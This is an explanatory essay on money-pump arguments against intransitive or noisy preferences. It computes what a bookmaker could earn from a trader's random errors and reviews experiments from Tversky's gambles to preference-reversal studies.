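The fees in the first two rows are the best uniform fees for those directions. On the way up, she takes the pen and then the mug almost at once, but it takes 152 offers on average before she pays $1.02 to swap the $4 mug for a worthless postcard. On the way down, the bookmaker splits the same $4 drop into two steps of $2, which take about 23 offers each. The two smaller mistakes together take far fewer offers than the single large one because the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with its size.

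A bookmaker who knows her values can price each swap to cost her $1.28 net. In the upward direction, the bookmaker charges $3.28 for each of the two upgrades, then pays her $2.72 to take the postcard in place of the mug. She then has the same 22% chance of accepting each swap. The circuit brings in $3.84 in about 14 offers, which recovers the full 27.8 cents per offer.

These figures are all long-run averages, and a bookmaker can take a substantial loss before they apply. Suppose the trader starts with the postcard and the fee is 10 cents. After four offers, there is a 96% chance that she has the mug. In that case, the bookmaker has collected 20 cents in fees and, on net, traded a mug for a postcard. If the bookmaker values the items as she does, this is a loss of $3.80.

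Getting the mug back takes another 61 offers on average. The whole circuit then earns 30 cents in 64 offers, so a cost of even one cent per offer produces a loss. (If the mug cost the bookmaker only 50 cents to buy, the bookmaker could sell it to her for up to $4 and forget about circles. That would be ordinary trade, and both would gain.)

Offering the swaps in the reverse direction looks profitable for the bookmaker at first. At the $1.07 fee, the first two accepted swaps bring in $2.14 in fees and $4 in goods. A bookmaker who stopped there would have made $6.14 in about 45 offers, or 13.6 cents per offer, but one who continues gives back the mug in the next swap.

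### A trader with a real cycle

Suppose the trader really has cyclical preferences, like the professor with three contracts. Apart from her errors, she values each item she is offered in the bookmaker's direction at v more than the one she holds. Her net gain from each swap is v − f, and the bookmaker earns f/(1 + exp((f − v)/s)) per offer. The table compares her with a trader who values the items equally, taking v as $1 and using the fee that earns the bookmaker the most from each trader.

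| Noise scale s | Income from noise alone | Income from a $1 cycle with noise |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.78 | $3.01 |
| $1 | 27.8 cents | 56.7 cents |
| $0.50 | 13.9 cents | 50.0 cents |
| $0.10 | 2.8 cents | 70.5 cents |
| $0.01 | 0.3 cents | 94.5 cents |

As s shrinks, the income from noise alone goes to zero, while the income from the cycle approaches the full dollar. With s at one cent, the bookmaker can charge 95 cents and she will nearly always pay. With s at $10, the cycle adds only 23 cents to the income from noise, and the two traders look almost the same.

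If the bookmaker charges a fee of exactly v, the trader's net gain is zero and she accepts half the time, however noisy she is. He can therefore always earn an average of at least v/2 per offer from a trader with a cycle, before costs. If v is $1 and each offer costs him 30 cents, he can make a profit at any level of noise. Noise alone doesn't guarantee this. At the same cost, he can't profit from a trader without a cycle if her s is below about $1.08.

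For the trader with one ranking, the value of her goods plus her money falls with every mistake, so every dollar the bookmaker gains in the long run comes from a mistake. The trader with a cycle has no such total, because each swap leaves her better off by her own preferences.

### Other kinds of error

The figure of 0.278s belongs to the logistic rule. Other errors give other limits, which are easiest to compare in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. (For the logistic rule, one standard deviation is 1.81s.)

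| How her errors vary | Best overcharge, in standard deviations | Highest loss per offer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.70 | 0.154 |
| Normal | 0.75 | 0.170 |
| Evenly spread over a fixed range | 0.87 | 0.217 |
| Equally likely to be a fixed amount too high or too low | 1.00 | 0.500 |

The last row is the worst case for any error that averages zero. The trader accepts an overcharge only when her error is at least that large, so her average loss can't exceed the average of her errors in the bookmaker's favour, counting her other errors as zero. That average is never more than half a standard deviation. Each of the first three rows also has a single best fee. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) proves this for a monopolist whose demand curve is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards, and the demand curves for all three rows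 are log-concave.

A bookmaker who could see each error before setting the price would charge exactly the amount of the error, earning an average of 69 cents per offer from a logistic trader with s at $1. Gustafsson would not hold these losses against the trader, since he thinks that losing to someone who knows more than you need not show irrationality.

A bookmaker's expected earnings have no upper limit if the trader sometimes chooses at random regardless of the price. Another of Monroe's imaginary subjects, Cate, knows exactly what the lottery ticket is worth to her, but 81.6% of the time she "trembles" and picks at random. At Monroe's prices, she makes the same mistakes as Beth, 40.8% of the time. At a price of 1,000, Beth would almost never buy, but Cate would still buy 40.8% of the time. A trader who trembled only 2% of the time would still accept one bad offer in a hundred, so a bookmaker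 charging $1,000 would earn an average of $10 per offer. Only running out of money or a rule against large payments would limit such a trader's losses. The claim that noise costs little therefore depends on mistakes becoming rarer as they become more expensive.

It also depends on s staying the same. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) treats a constant noise scale as an assumption that defines one class of models, and finds that predicting choices between large gambles from choices between small ones can give counterintuitive results. Someone with an s of $1 for mugs may well have an s of $3,000 for houses. The limit on their losses would then be $835 per offer, which is a lot of money even if it is small compared with the price of a house.

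### Careless on purpose

The trader may be making mistakes because avoiding them takes too much effort. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies choosers who set their choice probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a cost that depends on those probabilities. With a standard cost function based on entropy, their choices follow the logistic rule exactly. On one interpretation, this cost measures the care needed to carry out the choice one wants.

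The trader's loss then includes effort as well as money. Suppose choosing by coin toss takes no effort and s is $1. At the bookmaker's best fee, the trader loses 28 cents per offer on average and spends about 17 cents' worth of effort on being right 78% of the time. Being right every time would take 69 cents' worth of effort, so she is better off accepting some mistakes. The bookmaker still gets the 28 cents, but it would be wrong to advise her to be more careful with each offer, because the extra effort would be worth more than the money it saved.

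Fudenberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people seem to randomise because they want to. If the trader enjoys leaving things to chance, part of the fee pays for that enjoyment.

Monroe's third subject, Amy, has tastes that vary from one choice to the next, and she always follows her taste of the moment. She loses the same unit of money as often as Beth and Cate do, yet under her model every such loss counts as a gain in welfare. Monroe concludes that such models can't be used to determine what people ought to do, because under any acceptable theory, someone who ends up with less money and nothing to show for it is worse off. This argument is convincing for a ticket sold and bought back on the spot, but less so for Jim's adviser, who got three shorter walks for her fees.

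### Traders who hesitate, learn or quit

The calculations so far assume that the trader is as willing to swap something she holds as to choose between two new things. The blog post *Against Dutch Book Arguments* points out that people are often more reluctant to switch than to choose, and that enough reluctance could remove a cycle. If the trader needs an extra $1 of benefit before a swap feels even, the most the bookmaker can expect to earn from noise alone (with s at $1) falls from 27.8 to 12.0 cents per offer. An extra $3 lowers it to 1.8 cents. If she has a real cycle but her reluctance is greater than v, the bookmaker's income goes to zero as the noise does.

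Costs that the bookmaker pays only on accepted swaps, such as delivery, reduce profit by the same amounts, so a delivery cost of $1 also leaves 12.0 cents per offer. The bookmaker's problem is the textbook one of a monopolist facing logistic demand, which *Efficient Estimation of Structural Models via Sieves* (2022) uses as its opening example. Such costs reduce the profit but never eliminate it, because the bookmaker can always raise the fee and wait for a larger error. But the bookmaker pays c on every offer, even when the trader refuses, so a high enough c makes the pump unprofitable.

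The same post observes that a trader with a memory can stop as soon as she notices the pump, which limits her loss. If she quits after one circuit, the bookmaker should charge more, because there won't be a second. With three equally good mugs, s at $1 and c at 5 cents, the best fee is $3. On average, the circuit then takes 63 offers and still earns the bookmaker $5.84 after costs.

She might also learn, and Monroe suggests letting the noise in such models shrink as people gain experience of the market. If s starts at $1 and falls by 1% with every offer, noise can cost her at most about $28 in total, however long the bookmaker keeps going. If her errors last from one offer to the next, she is like Jim's adviser on a single day and soon stops paying.

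The simplest defence is to decide about all the offers at once. A hundred offers at 27.8 cents add up to $27.80, and a trader with an s of $1 would almost never get a $27.80 decision wrong. To do this, she only needs to know how error-prone she is and be able to turn the bookmaker away.

### Fees too small to charge

Gustafsson defends the assumption that some fee is always small enough for the victim to pay. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, disputes this. If someone prefers A to B by less than the value of the smallest coin, the bookmaker can't charge for the swap. The usual reply is that the bookmaker can use a lottery to charge the coin with a small probability. The post answers that the lottery has to be run on a physical device, and no device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities.

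This is correct, but it protects only preferences that hardly matter, as the post more or less concedes. With noise, the smallest coin matters when it is much larger than s. If s is a tenth of a cent and the smallest fee is one cent, a trader with no cycle pays it about once in 22,000 offers. Without that minimum, the bookmaker's most profitable fee would have been about an eighth of a cent, which would have earned less than three hundredths of a cent per offer, and almost any c would have wiped out that profit.

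### What the bookmaker has to find out

Turocy (2005), in *A Stronger Case for Transitive Preferences*, doubts that exploiters could usually learn enough to run a money pump, because they would first have to discover the cycle. Noise makes this harder. A bookmaker could offer free swaps to find out whether a trader values three items equally or has a $1 cycle. When s is $1, the cycle raises her acceptance rate from 50% to 73%, and a standard statistical test needs about 35 offers for an 80% chance of detecting it. When s is $10, the rate rises only to 52.5%, and the same test needs about 3,100 offers, which would cost the bookmaker more than $150 at 5 cents each.

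Pumping noise takes less research. The bookmaker can use items of roughly equal value and needs only a rough idea of s, since a fee half as large as the best one brings in 79% of the maximum and a fee twice as large brings in 66%. Ignorance costs the bookmaker more when the items are unequal. In the example with the postcard, the pen and the mug, it reduced earnings from 27.8 cents to 2 or 7 cents.

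Economists and computer scientists call the same problem dynamic pricing, where a seller learns what buyers will pay by trying out prices. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton started this line of work in 2003, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. They measured a seller's "regret", the expected revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the buyers in advance and sets the best fixed price. *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) interprets regret as what a firm would pay for market research that revealed the demand curve.

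When the seller knows little about demand, regret over T offers grows at least in proportion to the square root of T. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) shows that this holds even if the seller knows every value a buyer might have and doesn't know only how common each one is. Regret per offer can still become small over many offers. If total regret grows at this rate, making a hundred times as many offers cuts the regret per offer to a tenth. But a bookmaker who can make a trader only twenty offers may use most of them to find the right fee.

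A bookmaker who hopes to profit from noise also needs to learn early how large the trader's errors are, more than anything else about the trader. *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing* (2021) shows that a seller who knows exactly how buyers' errors vary can keep regret down to the order of the logarithm of T, even without knowing how buyers value the product's features. If the seller knows those values but not the size of the errors, regret grows at least on the order of the square root of T.

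### Rival bookmakers

A successful bookmaker would attract competitors. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, even if their preferences are inconsistent over time. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds transaction costs and finds that such losses then become plausible, but only for people who mispredict their own future behaviour.

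The theorem assumes consumers who don't make random errors, so it doesn't strictly cover the noisy trader, but competition would push down the fee she faces too. With s at $1, equally good mugs and costs of 5 cents per offer, the fee would fall from $1.28 to about 11 cents, where it just covers the bookmakers' costs. She would then lose 5 cents per offer instead of 27.8. With no costs, the fee and her losses would both fall to zero. But more bookmakers may also make more offers, and if she received about six times as many, she would lose more in total than before.

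## Tversky's gambles and the dispute over whether their cycles were noise

The noisy trader was defined to have a fixed ranking, so any cycle in her choices was noise. Researchers can't observe real people's preferences directly. For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have argued over whether people's choices among Tversky's small set of gambles reflect cyclical preferences or only noise, and much of the argument is about how to distinguish the two.

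### Five gambles and a spinner

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles. He started from a rule of thumb that an employer might use. The employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so he treats a gap of up to three IQ points as a tie and hires the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on IQ.

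Tversky hoped that gamblers would do something similar with these five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Each step down the list widened the black part by 15 degrees. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and choose the bigger prize. Gambles a and e differed by 60 degrees, and he expected the same people to choose the better chance in that pair.

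Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, asking them three times about each neighbouring pair and about a and e. He kept those who usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took e over a. Eight qualified, compared with about three expected if they had all chosen by coin toss. In a test on 36 other students, 13 met the same criterion with these gambles. Only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, about as many as coin tosses would produce.

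The eight participants came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they chose four times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, with unrelated gambles mixed in, so each participant made 20 choices per pair. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

Participant 4 described almost exactly the rule Tversky had imagined, which was to choose the gamble with the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the one with the higher chance when they were far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." The participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

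Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his statistical test rejected it for five of them.

### Five significant violations or one

Tversky's test measured how much less likely a person's answers would be if that person satisfied weak transitivity. He replaced each choice frequency that violated it with 50% and compared the likelihood of the answers before and after the change. He then looked up the result in a chi-square table, using one degree of freedom for each frequency he had replaced.

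In 1985 the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis with a different reference distribution, and only one of the violations was still significant, as Regenwetter and colleagues recount. The standard table is a poor fit because the number of observed frequencies that violate weak transitivity depends partly on luck. Weak transitivity sets limits on choice probabilities, not exact values, and if a person's true probability is right at the 50% limit, the observed frequency will fall on the wrong side about half the time.

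A fair test has to allow for someone who has strong preferences between neighbouring gambles but is exactly undecided about the other six pairs. Anywhere from none to six of that person's choice frequencies for those pairs may fall on the wrong side, so the test statistic should be compared with an average of chi-square distributions with zero to six degrees of freedom. Tversky's participant 6 had one offending frequency and a test statistic of 7.36. By the standard table, chance produces a value that high less than 1% of the time, but the undecided person would reach it about 8% of the time.

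The statistic also depends on which frequencies the test replaces. Participant 4 had the largest statistic, 15.94, because Tversky replaced three frequencies. Only one needed replacing, because this participant's choice of c over d 70% of the time is the only one of the ten frequencies that contradicts the ranking d, e, b, c, a. Measured against that ranking, the statistic falls to about 3.3.

Few people noticed Iverson and Falmagne's correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's, and fewer than ten that acknowledged its effect on Tversky's result. At least 110 studies published after 1985 still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

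Iverson later reached a different conclusion. In 2005 he, Myung and Karabatsos used Bayesian methods to compare several models of Tversky's data, and Tversky's own account performed best. The 1985 test checked whether the data rule out weak transitivity, while the 2005 comparison measured how well each model on a list explains them. A model can pass the test and still lose the comparison, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the list left out mixtures of transitive rankings, the explanation they favour. They also argue that even a clear violation of weak transitivity wouldn't settle the matter, for the reason that Jim's adviser illustrates.

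### Testing the triangle inequalities

So they tested whether each participant's frequencies could have come from some mixture of rankings. With five gambles, this means checking 20 triangle inequalities together.

A transitive ranking can agree with at most four of the five statements "a over b", "b over c", "c over d", "d over e" and "e over a". In a mixture of rankings, the frequencies of these five choices can therefore add up to at most 4. Participant 1's add up to 4.10. Someone who rotated among five transitive rankings could have come within two percentage points of this seemingly blatant cycle on the average pair. With 20 answers per pair, a gap that small could easily be luck, and the test gives it a probability of 34%.

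Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the limits, but only participant 3 did so significantly (p = 0.01), with participant 6 on the borderline (p = 0.05). Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Tversky had picked these eight from 18 people because they seemed prone to cycles. Nobody tested the other ten, but they were probably less prone to cycles. If all ten had passed, one failure in 18 would be about what a 5% test produces by chance.

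The team then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening. One set of gambles was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. In a second set, every gamble had the same average payout of $8.80, which made the trade-offs harder. The third set used gift certificates for things such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals as prizes. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in every set, and played one of them for real.

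That produced 54 data sets, three per student. Regenwetter and colleagues write that 23 of them fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly, though the results they list show 36 with no departure. Only two departures were significant, no more than a 5% test would produce by chance across 54 data sets. But both came from the same student, number 16, and two false alarms scattered at random would fall on the same student only about 4% of the time, so that student's departures may well have been real.

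They also reanalysed older experiments. Of 107 data sets that pooled answers from different people, 12 fell outside the limits, 4 of them significantly. The results are harder to attribute to chance in a study of food-hoarding jays, where 4 of the 12 birds violated the limits significantly. A 5% test would produce that many violations by luck in about one such study in 450.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a person has transitive preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses wrongly a third of the time, has the same choice frequencies as Jim's adviser and passes. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations, but that figure is an average over 1,000 patterns drawn at random from outside the limits, so it doesn't cover cyclical choosers whose mistakes put them inside. The team accepts that a mixture of intransitive preferences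 might explain the same data, and argues that the simpler model should be kept until someone finds a better one.

Whether participant 1's answers come from a real cycle or from rotating rankings may not matter much to a bookmaker. If the participant treats each offer as a fresh question and the fee is too small to affect the answer, the bookmaker needs about 6.1 offers on average to lead the participant through all five gambles and back to the start, collecting five fees. In either case, the bookmaker earns 0.82 of a fee per offer, compared with half a fee from someone who decides by coin flip.

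### What the cycle counts measured

Many researchers had simply counted cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues did the same with their own students' answers to see how many they would find. They treated each student's first answers to all the pairs as one pass, the second answers as another, and so on for 20 passes. Five gambles contain ten groups of three, so the 20 passes in each data set give 200 chances to find a cycle.

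Among the 52 data sets that passed the triangle test, the number of cycles ranged from 0 to 55. One data set that fit perfectly had 49 cycles. The two data sets from student 16 that failed the test had 29 and 46.

Someone who chose by flipping a coin would average 50 cycles out of 200, and their choice frequencies would fit a mixture of rankings perfectly. A count near 50 can therefore mean that the student found the gambles hard to tell apart. But a student who ranked the gambles from a to e, except for always taking e over a, would produce 60 cycles, and random mistakes would pull that count down towards 50. The triangle test instead checks for choice frequencies that no mixture of rankings could produce.

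Counting violated inequalities is no better. Tversky's participant 1 violated six of the 20, each by a little, and the test gives a 34% probability of a departure that large. Participant 5 violated only one, yet the probability is lower, at 20%. Regenwetter and colleagues compare this to tossing ten coins 20 times each. If every coin lands heads nine or eleven times, there is no reason to suspect any of them, but a coin that lands heads all 20 times is suspicious even if the other nine land heads about half the time.

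### When answers are not independent

The triangle test assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every question. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has long disputed this assumption. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), he argues that choice frequencies can lead to wrong conclusions if people's answers are correlated or their preferences drift during the experiment. He had proposed two statistics to detect such patterns. Regenwetter and four co-authors defended using frequencies that year, but conceded that doing so gives the wrong diagnosis in some of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples.

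*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives one such example. A third of participants prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X first, Y second and Z third. In the pooled answers, X is chosen over Y two thirds of the time, as is Y over Z and X over Z. These frequencies satisfy strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, although two thirds of the participants have cyclical preferences. One person whose preferences change from week to week could produce the same pattern.

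Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, uses whole patterns of answers. Three pairs allow eight patterns, six transitive and two cyclical. In the model, each person has one true pattern that stays the same while they answer, and each question has its own error rate. The researcher asks each question twice. If a question has an error rate of e, a person gives two different answers to it with probability 2e(1 − e), so the researcher can estimate e from how often the two answers differ.

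Repeating the questions also makes accidental cycles easy to spot. Someone with a fixed ranking and a 20% error rate on every question will show a cycle in 16% of single passes, but will show the same cycle twice in a row less than 2% of the time, because that takes the same mistakes twice. Someone with a true cycle and the same error rate will show it twice in a row 26% of the time.

The model's main assumption is that nobody's true pattern changes between the two passes. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, adapts the model to a single person who answers the questions many times, to estimate how often that person's true preferences are intransitive.

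### Lotteries built to cycle

Tversky complained that without a theory to guide the choice of gambles, researchers were unlikely to find consistent cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took their guidance from a paradox that the mathematicians Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959, the principle behind nontransitive dice. Their most successful set had these three lotteries:

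- X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y pays £10 for certain.
- Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always picked the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a cycle.

The researchers gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven such sets, one of them a control with more conventional lotteries. The students chose within each pair, then ranked the three lotteries in every set, and later chose within each pair again. Excluding the control, 26.5% of passes contained a cycle, barely more than the 25% that coin-flipping would give. But the rate varied widely between sets. It was only 6% for the control, while the set above produced cycles in 59% of first passes and 60% of second passes.

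Figures that high are hard to explain as noise. If people draw a new ranking for each question, at most a third of passes can be cycles. If everyone has a fixed ranking and makes errors, the share of cycles can reach 50%, but only if they never err on two of the questions and guess on the third.

The results in that set support Birnbaum's warning about relying on choice frequencies. On the first pass, 77 students chose Y over X, 75 chose Z over Y and 85 chose X over Z. As probabilities, these add up to 2.37, well over the mixture's limit of 2. On the second pass, the counts were 66, 54 and 61, which add up to 1.81 and satisfy the triangle inequality. Yet the number of cycles hardly changed, from 59 to 60. All 59 on the first pass went in the same direction, while 18 of the 60 on the second went the other way and cancelled part of the pattern in the totals.

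Butler and Pogrebna offer further evidence that most of the cycles weren't mistakes. Students gave the same answer to a repeated question 68% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%. They repeated a whole pattern in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those patterns were cycles. The more consistent half of the students showed more cycles, an average of 6.2 out of a possible 20 against 4.6 for the rest. If cycles were mostly mistakes, the less consistent half should have had more of them.

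The students' rankings of all three lotteries are also evidence against the random-ranking explanation. Students chose the certain £10 over Z only 35.5% of the time, yet ranked it first of the three 48.5% of the time. Anyone who ranks it first must rank it above Z, so no fixed mixture of rankings could produce both figures. The students may have compared the lotteries differently when they saw all three together.

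Birnbaum had been sceptical. In 2008, he and a co-author argued that the burden of proof should lie with anyone who thinks intransitive models describe more than 5% of people. But when he applied his own model to the Warwick data, he found convincing evidence of cyclical preferences in three of the eleven sets, where an estimated 51%, 34% and 38% of participants had them. Across all eleven sets, the estimated share of participants with the more common of the two cycles averaged 18%.

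The model fits his best case, the set with the 51% estimate, poorly. In that set, 33 students showed the common cycle on the first pass but not the second, and only 13 showed it on the second but not the first. Under the model, these numbers should be about equal. Ranking the lotteries between the passes may have changed some students' minds. The model fits the other two sets well, though, so the case for real cycles doesn't depend on this one.

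The cycles mostly run in the opposite direction to the one predicted by the theory that inspired the lotteries. Students tended to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of what they would choose by picking the likelier winner. Birnbaum finds this more consistent with regret theory, in which people give extra weight to missing out on a much larger prize. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepts that the evidence for regret cycles is stronger. He adds that he and Pogrebna had been agnostic about the direction, because they had also borrowed features from older experiments in which cycles ran in the direction regret theory predicts.

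### Fast choices and slow mistakes

Timing the answers is another way to separate noise from preference. People take longer and make more mistakes when they value the options almost equally. A cycle caused by noise should therefore contain at least one slow choice.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, apply this idea to two existing experiments on lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. As a rough first check, they called a choice fast if the person's average time on that pair was below the person's median time. Fast choices alone made up 54% of the violations of weak transitivity in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

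Their full method is stricter. Suppose someone picks x over y 60% of the time. The obvious conclusion is that they prefer x, but lopsided noise could produce the same figure. They might feel a slight pull towards x on most occasions and a strong pull towards y on a few, so that y is ahead on average. In that case the y choices would be the quick ones, and y would be leading among the fastest answers. The method therefore requires x to be ahead at every deadline t:

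p(x,y) × F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x) × F(y,x)(t)

Here F(x,y)(t) is the share of the x choices that the person made within time t, and F(y,x)(t) is the same for the y choices.

The proof assumes that stronger pulls give faster answers, so the answers within a given time are those where the pull exceeded some threshold. The average pull towards x equals the gap between the two sides of the formula, added up over all thresholds. If the gap is never negative, the average can't be negative either, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the noise averages zero.

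A revealed transitivity violation is a cycle in which every link passes this test and at least one passes it strictly. Jim's adviser wouldn't produce one if she answered faster when one meeting place was much closer than the other. On any given day, the amounts by which A is closer than B, B is closer than C, and C is closer than A add up to zero. Their averages also add up to zero, so they can't all favour the cycle.

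The method confirmed 19% of the weak-transitivity violations in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The rest remain undecided, since a cycle that fails the test isn't thereby shown to be noise. The difference is illustrated by two people from the scanner experiment, who chose among five lotteries ranging from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400 (in experimental dollars, worth one euro cent each).

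| | First link | Second link | Closing link | Every link revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 26 | 55% | 80% | 60% | no |
| Participant 27 | 65% | 90% | 60% | yes |

Participant 26's response times left the preference that would close the cycle in doubt. Participant 27 repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up all of that added chance for a larger prize. This is the reverse of Tversky's pattern. Cycles like this, in which one large step undoes a series of small concessions, were the most common kind in the two experiments. Participant 27's choices also violate the triangle inequality, with a total of 2.15, while participant 26's satisfy it, with 1.95.

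Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call their evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. The theorem is about true probabilities and response times, but the experiments provide only estimates. Participant 27's 60% on the pair that closes the cycle is about 12 answers out of 20. A fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads at least 12 times in about a quarter of trials, so some of the confirmed cycles are probably due to chance.

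The method also depends entirely on the link between speed and strength of preference. If Jim's adviser took equally long to answer no matter how much closer one meeting place was, her majority choice would lead at every deadline, and the test would wrongly indicate a cyclical preference. To support the link, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1902, including several on choices between lotteries. The link would have to fail quite badly to account for all the cycles they found.

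### When people cycle

Tversky explained the cycles by proposing that people ignore small differences. A rival explanation is that people weigh every difference but give large ones more than their proportional share, so several small differences count for less than one large difference of the same total size. According to *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), either account can produce the cycles, and nobody had compared them directly before.

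How the options are displayed also affects whether people choose transitively. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes three experiments that found violations of transitivity using the statistical method Regenwetter's team had recommended. People differed widely, but they were much more likely to be transitive when the display made it easy to judge each option as a whole. Tversky's cards instead encouraged people to compare prize with prize and disc with disc.

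## Money pumps run on laboratory subjects and computed from shopping records

People's answers also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose between two bets or to put a price on each. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called preference reversal. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported it in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971).

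Anyone who answers this way is open to a money pump. An experimenter can sell them the riskier bet at their high price, swap it for the safer one, and buy the safer one at their low price. Researchers have made these trades with laboratory subjects. Economists have also used supermarket records to calculate how much a hypothetical trader could have taken from ordinary households.

### A student loses 149 points

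Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview in which Lichtenstein tried the trade on a male college student. The student had just taken part in an experiment that included these two bets.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 points (11 chances in 36) | 150 points (25 in 36) | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 400 points (35 chances in 36) | 100 points (1 in 36) | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |

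All three times he saw the pair, he chose B. Lichtenstein asked whether he would give her 550 points for A, and he agreed that this was reasonable. She then offered him B in exchange for A. He wanted B, but remarked, "I'm losing money." She then bought B from him for 401 points, one more than his own price. He again had no bet, and she was 149 points ahead.

The student saw the problem but struggled to find an answer he wanted to change. To make his prices agree with his choices, he would have had to cut his price for A to 399 points or less, but he thought A was worth more. He didn't want to switch his choice to A either, because he would be happier playing B. Lichtenstein told him she had pushed him as far as she could "short of actually insulting you".

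Noise could produce such answers, but not often. If he had one settled preference, made independent errors each time, and got each comparison right at least half the time, he would contradict himself in the same way three times running at most once in eight. But his price for A varied a good deal. Lichtenstein would have made 99 points at his lowest bid and 249 at his highest.

His behavior was common. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that in the 1971 experiment with imaginary payoffs and selling prices, subjects chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of answers. They made the opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, in only 3.1%. When people played for points that the experimenters later turned into money, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting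 their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation was that people pricing a bet start from the prize and don't lower that figure enough to allow for the chance of losing. For a safe bet the figure needs little lowering, so the price is about right, but the price of a long shot ends up too high.

### Real money and cheap mistakes

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this work as applied to economics. They expected reversals to fade once people had a reason to think carefully. Instead, when people chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 70% of the time if the bets were for real money, compared with 56% if they weren't.

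Braga shows that this result depends on how one counts. Real money made the reversals less lopsided but hardly changed how common they were. As a share of all answers, standard reversals fell from 29.0% to 26.4%, and opposite reversals rose from 5.7% to 8.4%. The reversal rate among choices of the safer bet went up because real money made people choose that bet less often (36% of the time instead of 49%).

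Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that even real money gave people little reason to be consistent. In one experiment he reanalysed, inconsistent answers cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision. Each decision had only a 1 in 18 chance of counting, but even when one counted, the average cost was only about 12 cents. Braga replies that Harrison could see only part of the cost, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. If the true value of the riskier bet is well below both stated prices, the cost could easily be four times as high.

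When Harrison made the safer bet worth $1 more than the riskier one on average, reversals of both kinds fell from 45% to 10% of answers. This fits the idea that mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive. But the extra dollar was between 26% and 79% of the riskier bet's average payout, and almost any theory predicts consistent answers when one bet is that much better.

### Holding people to their answers

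*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) and *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) report experiments that ran money pumps on participants. When people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, Chu and Chu made them trade through the full cycle and lose money. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), participants who faced the same bets again quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also avoided being exploited on new pairs of bets.

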